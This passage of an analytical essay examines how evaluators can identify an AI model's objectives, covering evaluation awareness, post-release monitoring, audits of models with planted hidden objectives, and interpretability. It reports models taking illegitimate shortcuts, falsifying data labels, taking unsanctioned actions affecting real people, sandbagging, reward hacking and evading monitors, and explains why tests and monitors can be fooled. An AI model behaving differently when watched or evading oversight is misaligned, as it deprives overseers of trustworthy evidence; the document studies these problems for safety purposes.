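Written reasoning can therefore miss most of a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it acknowledged that the model did not always put this awareness into words, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. The 80 percent figure has a different weakness. A model that called every situation a test would score 100 percent,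 so we also need to know how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test.

It is harmless for a model to notice a test if it then does what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's method tries to allow for this. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. Only scores of 6 or more count, and these require a link between the awareness and a concrete choice. cheema objects that the system card still does not estimate the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

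*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tried to measure this in another Anthropic model. The task offered a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

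This experiment perturbs the signal, and it needs an exclusion restriction. The added description must change only whether the model thinks it is in a test, and not, for example, its understanding of what the user wants. Even then, the model may not take the shortcut 34 percent of the time in real use, because it may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the description. If it did in half of those runs, and suspicion had the same effect as being told, then it took the shortcut in 61 percent of the other half.

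Apollo's results for Astra show how a model's awareness of being tested can weaken evidence of good behaviour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment or misalignment, because the model so often mentioned being evaluated and the testing lasted only three days.

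### When the subject responds to the experimenter's purpose

A liver can respond to a drug, for instance by producing more of the enzymes that break it down, but its response depends on the dose, not on whether the dose is given for treatment or for a study. This is why injecting a drug that the patient previously swallowed adds information about elimination. Patients are less predictable, and someone who takes their tablets faithfully only in the week before a clinic visit will have blood levels there that don't represent the rest of the year.

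An agent that knows when it is being tested can make every experiment misleading in the same way. Suppose the bus manager knows which garages an analyst is studying, and at those garages he behaves as if he had reward A. Data from two garages with different routes would identify reward A exactly, the spare equation would hold, and a tenth garage would confirm the result. Studying more garages removes the ambiguity about which reward explains the choices the analyst observes, but it can't show that the same reward explains how he runs the garages nobody is studying.

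In the Lucas critique, firms change their behaviour when the government changes a tax, but they do not respond to the economist who estimates the equation. In an alignment test, the agent can respond to the measurement itself. To predict that response, an evaluator would need to know the agent's objective and its beliefs about testing, which the test was supposed to reveal.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its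 actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. As with the insurance buyer, the behaviour alone does not show whether the model was willing to harm real people or believed that no real people were involved.

Newer models behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated caused this. Both explanations fit the test results, but only improved training gives a reason to expect better behaviour in use.

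Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which every network and outside target was simulated. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these tests overstate the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models acted out of bounds after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. A model that mistakes reality for a test could be dangerous even if it would never knowingly harm anyone.

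### Tests drawn from real use

One response is to build tests from tasks people have already given models. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the responses of any tools they used. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53 percent. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, the drop was about 57 percent. This is good evidence that suspicion stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, but the models may have had suspicions they didn't state.

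To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had a judge model compare each of Astra's runs with the original and pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A better judge might find more clues. The judge may also have partly noticed differences in style rather than realism, because various other models produced the original runs.

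This method identifies how often a new model misbehaves, in ways the monitor can recognise, at the last step of tasks like the old ones. It does so only if the simulation does not change the model's behaviour, the monitor's flags are accurate, and future tasks resemble past ones. It does not identify how the model would behave over a whole task, because other models took the earlier steps and Astra might have taken different ones. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risks inside the company than for predicting behaviour among outside customers. The situations that worry evaluators most are also rare in ordinary work.

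### Monitoring after release

Watching the model in actual use avoids extrapolating from a test. OpenAI now runs a misalignment monitor on all external use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitor detects misbehaviour reliably, its results identify the rate of misbehaviour under current conditions.

The model may behave well only because it expects to be monitored. That does not bias the estimate while the monitor stays on, because the estimate is then meant to describe monitored use. The estimate no longer applies if someone switches the monitor off or the model finds somewhere it believes is unmonitored. The reliability of monitors is also uncertain, since Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to do so during certain sabotage tasks. O'Brien notes broad agreement that models need monitoring after release, but also that validated methods are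 still at an early stage.

Evidence from monitoring also comes late. A million uses without a serious incident would support a rate of serious incidents below about 3 in a million, if conditions stay the same, but monitoring would record the first irreversible accident only after it had happened.

### Settings the model cannot tell apart from use

Evaluators can stage rare and dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur, but the staging has to be convincing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In its tests, AISI found no model that sabotaged research unprompted, but it cited models' growing awareness of being evaluated as a reason for caution.

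If the model can't tell such a setting from use, its behaviour there identifies what it would do in the same situation in use. But establishing that it can't tell means ruling out every possible clue. Evaluators can show that a particular judge found no clue, or that the model mentioned none, but the model may respond to one that nobody has thought of. The next generation of models may also recognise a setting that deceives today's.

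Santos-Grueiro's limit treats test and use symmetrically, so evaluators can satisfy the assumption without perfectly realistic tests by making ordinary use look more like a test. If the features that mark tests also appear at random in real work, they no longer reliably indicate a test. Road authorities can do something similar by putting up many camera boxes and leaving most of them empty. Drivers who can't tell which boxes contain cameras will pass them all at the same speed, so the readings from a few working cameras show how fast people drive past the empty boxes, but not how fast they drive where there is no box.

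## A model with a planted objective: what access to the inside adds

An auditor who has a copy of an AI model can examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour. A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that converts text into numbers and uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training sets the constants in these calculations, called weights. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. Reading the activations gives the auditor an additional measured output, like sampling the gut as well as the blood after someone swallows a tablet.

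To find out how much this helps, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and coauthors did this in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the scoring's designers did not intend, and they trained the model to conceal it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which one hidden motivation drives dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips.

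Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Asking the model directly never revealed it under realistic conditions, according to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into "features" that people can try to interpret, could recover the objective. Training a model to conceal an objective changes what it writes but may leave traces of the objective in its activations.

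People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore gave it to AI agents, which start afresh each time. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. They won mainly by using interpretability and the data search. In one investigation, an agent examined the model's internals and hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so their success rate may not carry over to other models.

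### Success rates by type of access

Testing a single hidden objective gives little evidence about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that showed it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

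Two other audits included harmless models, which made false alarms possible. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find which of five models had learned to hide their abilities in tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used two harmless models and three that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal the sabotage.

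| Audit | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and coauthors' model | One AI agent with chat, internal tools and training data | 13% of attempts |
| Marks and coauthors' model | Many such agents, with their findings combined | 42% of attempts |
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | Chat, plus an AI model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% of attempts |
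| AuditBench | Chat, plus a tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% of attempts |
| Hidden abilities | Chat and internal tools | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Hidden abilities | The same, plus permission to train the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Overt saboteurs | A person working with an AI agent | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

In theory, an extra output can't make a model less identifiable, because the analyst can ignore it. In AuditBench, though, some internal tools made the investigator perform worse. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted its limited effort pursuing them. Across five internal tools, average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but fell by almost 4 percentage points on models with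 the stronger training. A more capable investigator might avoid these practical failures.

Internal tools were most useful for suggesting what to ask. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 using another internal tool. But having the model continue varied texts worked in 15. That method probably works better on models that learned from documents, since continuing a text can lead a model to reproduce its training data.

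*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and found that auditors using chat alone detected a bias more often when the model's written reasoning used it more often (a correlation of 0.79). In Lamerton and Roger's tests on models secretly loyal to a politician, auditing by conversation detected nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician, whereas a monitor reading the training data flagged planted examples.

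AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses, and the investigator knows there is something to find. Taylor and colleagues' auditors did not have this advantage, and at first they accused all three harmless models. Training was their most useful perturbation. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its abilities. But it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

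### What an AI researcher can do that a biologist cannot

Each kind of access to a model removes, in principle, a different obstacle to identification.

| What the researcher can do | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|
| Copy the model exactly | Differences between subjects, such as patients who absorb or eliminate a drug at different rates |
| Reset it | After-effects of earlier experiments, such as shoppers having already stocked up |
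| Read every activation | Unmeasured states, such as the amount of drug in the gut |
| Change any activation | Pathways that compensate for each other, and instruments that have unwanted side effects |
| Inspect the training data | Ignorance of what the system learned from |

Copying and resetting a model makes repeated experiments much more informative. Rust needed ten years of records to estimate one manager's choice probabilities, while an AI researcher can put a model in the same situation thousands of times in an afternoon. The copies have identical weights, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that two subjects are alike. But the model may still adopt different roles in different contexts, so its copies may pursue different objectives across those contexts.

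A researcher can also compare a model with its earlier version. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the oracle receives only the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), so its answer reflects what the fine-tuning changed.

An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what we can learn by changing activations. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we only watch inputs and outputs, we can explain the output by *A* alone, by *B* alone or by both. The first two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't decide between them. But if we set *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out *B*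 alone. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out *A* alone, which leaves only the explanation with both nodes.

The exclusion restriction is much easier to defend here than in economics. Wright had to argue that rainfall shifted the supply of a crop and not the demand. Someone who sets a single activation knows from the arithmetic that every other change results from it. However, the new value may never occur in normal operation and may activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

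Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that a keyword search of the training data exposes the planted misalignment within seconds. That is a good reason to give auditors the data, but it is weak evidence that such a search would find an objective nobody planted, because an objective that emerged from millions of ordinary examples might not be described in any of them.

A researcher with full access can read the value of every parameter from the stored weights, so structural identifiability in the usual sense is no longer in question. The researcher still lacks a description of what the weights do, and more than one description may fit.

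### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by finding a simpler algorithm inside it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could calculate this in several ways. For example, it could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the answers, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The task is to identify which steps the network performs and where in the network it performs them.

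One common strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. They then interpreted each neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations, which gave an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

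As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, but did not make the interpretation unique.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because they count the same algorithm more than once when it is located in different neurons. The tests also don't strictly check what an explanation leaves out. In the two-node example, testing the omitted node eliminated the wrong answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every omission. They also note that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation is good enough for predicting and controlling behaviour. Marschak's maxim supports this for some decisions. An engineer who wants to block one harmful action may only need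 to know that a particular change blocks it. But to predict behaviour in a new setting, the engineer may need to know which explanation is right.

Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, but researchers have found the same problem on a smaller scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to drive pretrained models' answers to questions and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the circuits researchers discover depend on their analysis choices, and recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how stable the result is.

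### Maps that can make any algorithm fit

A network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. To find it, researchers transform the activations with an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges them into new variables. They then swap the values of some of these variables between inputs, as before, and check whether the network responds as the algorithm would. If it does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

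Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this means very little if the map can take any form. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers.
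- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task is then a causal abstraction of the network. Roughly, the map can decode the input from the activations and can be built so that a swap produces whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

This also happens in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But the maps failed on names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new cases can reveal when a map has memorised its examples.

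An unrestricted map causes the same problem as the unrestricted planner did in the chess beginner example. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, on the hypothesis that networks represent information linearly. In Sutter and colleagues' language task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, so the match roughly tracked the model's ability. This seems a good reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't justify the preference formally.

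*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) leaves open which maps are admissible. Some small networks store sequences in clearly nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss, but some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive. *Parasite Features* (2026) supports the concern about permissiveness with evidence from language models. Pure rotations of the activations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but a more general linear map could find false pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The restriction on maps is an identifying assumption, like an economist's exclusion restriction, and needs its own evidence.

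### Which variable is the objective?

Even a unique map of a network's computation would not identify any part of it as the objective. In a compartment model, the modeller labels the compartments, so an experimenter who wants to tell absorption from elimination knows to sample the gut. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance where to take the equivalent sample, or whether the model has a separate objective to sample.

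Suppose a machine takes over from the bus manager. Inside it we find four numbers: −0.02 and −3.76 for keeping and replacing a new engine, and −0.48 and −0.96 for keeping and replacing an old one. The machine chooses each action with probability e raised to its number, which reproduces the manager's choices. The numbers could be the fixed rewards of a machine that ignores the future. They could also have been calculated from reward A, in which case the machine would recalculate them if the routes changed. On the longer routes, it would replace 38 percent of old engines in the first case and 20 percent in the second. We could tell the two cases apart by changing the machine's information about its routes, but not by reading the numbers more precisely. The numbers would change only in the second case.

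Such experiments require a definition of an objective, for example something that stays fixed while the agent recalculates its plans. They also leave some ambiguity about the objective's sign. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as the same if they differ only in swapping the values 0 and 1. We likewise need a convention to say that the chess beginner wants to win rather than lose, such as the convention that agents generally want what they try to bring about.

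Planted objectives give auditors labelled examples from which to learn what to look for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes measuring how an auditor's success changes with each of these resources, but its method needs models for which the right answer is known. Auditors who learn from such models have to assume that planted objectives look like natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt this, since narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no examples of it. When its oracles guessed a model's secret word, their confidence separated right from wrong answers better than chance, but far from perfectly. The paper therefore recommends checking the most confident answers by hand.

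Another approach is to have a model write the labels. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use one copy of a model to turn activations into text and another to try to reconstruct the activations from that text. According to Dubach, agents with this tool won the hidden-objective game 12 to 15 percent of the time without the training data, four to five times as often as agents with other tools. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper on the method reports that the explanations become more informative during training.

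Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean. The two copies could use "cat" to mean "dog" and reconstruct the activations just as well. Their training discourages such codes. Dubach explains that the copies first learn from text that another Claude model generated as a guess at what a model's thoughts would sound like, and that a penalty then keeps their writing close to that style. This makes the explanations readable, but part of their style comes from the starting text rather than from the activations.

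Even a clear definition may not be enough. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible action. The predicted images may look good because people are happy or because someone has tampered with the cameras. ARC asks whether anyone could always tell such mechanisms apart by examining the system's calculations.

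The post's closest example of a hard case is a test for prime numbers. To test *n*, we choose a smaller number *a* and check whether *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), whichever *a* we choose. Even if we inspect every step of the test, we can't tell whether a number passed because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors. Mathematicians later found tests that separate these cases, and ARC knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test can tell apart. Still, the post gives only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.
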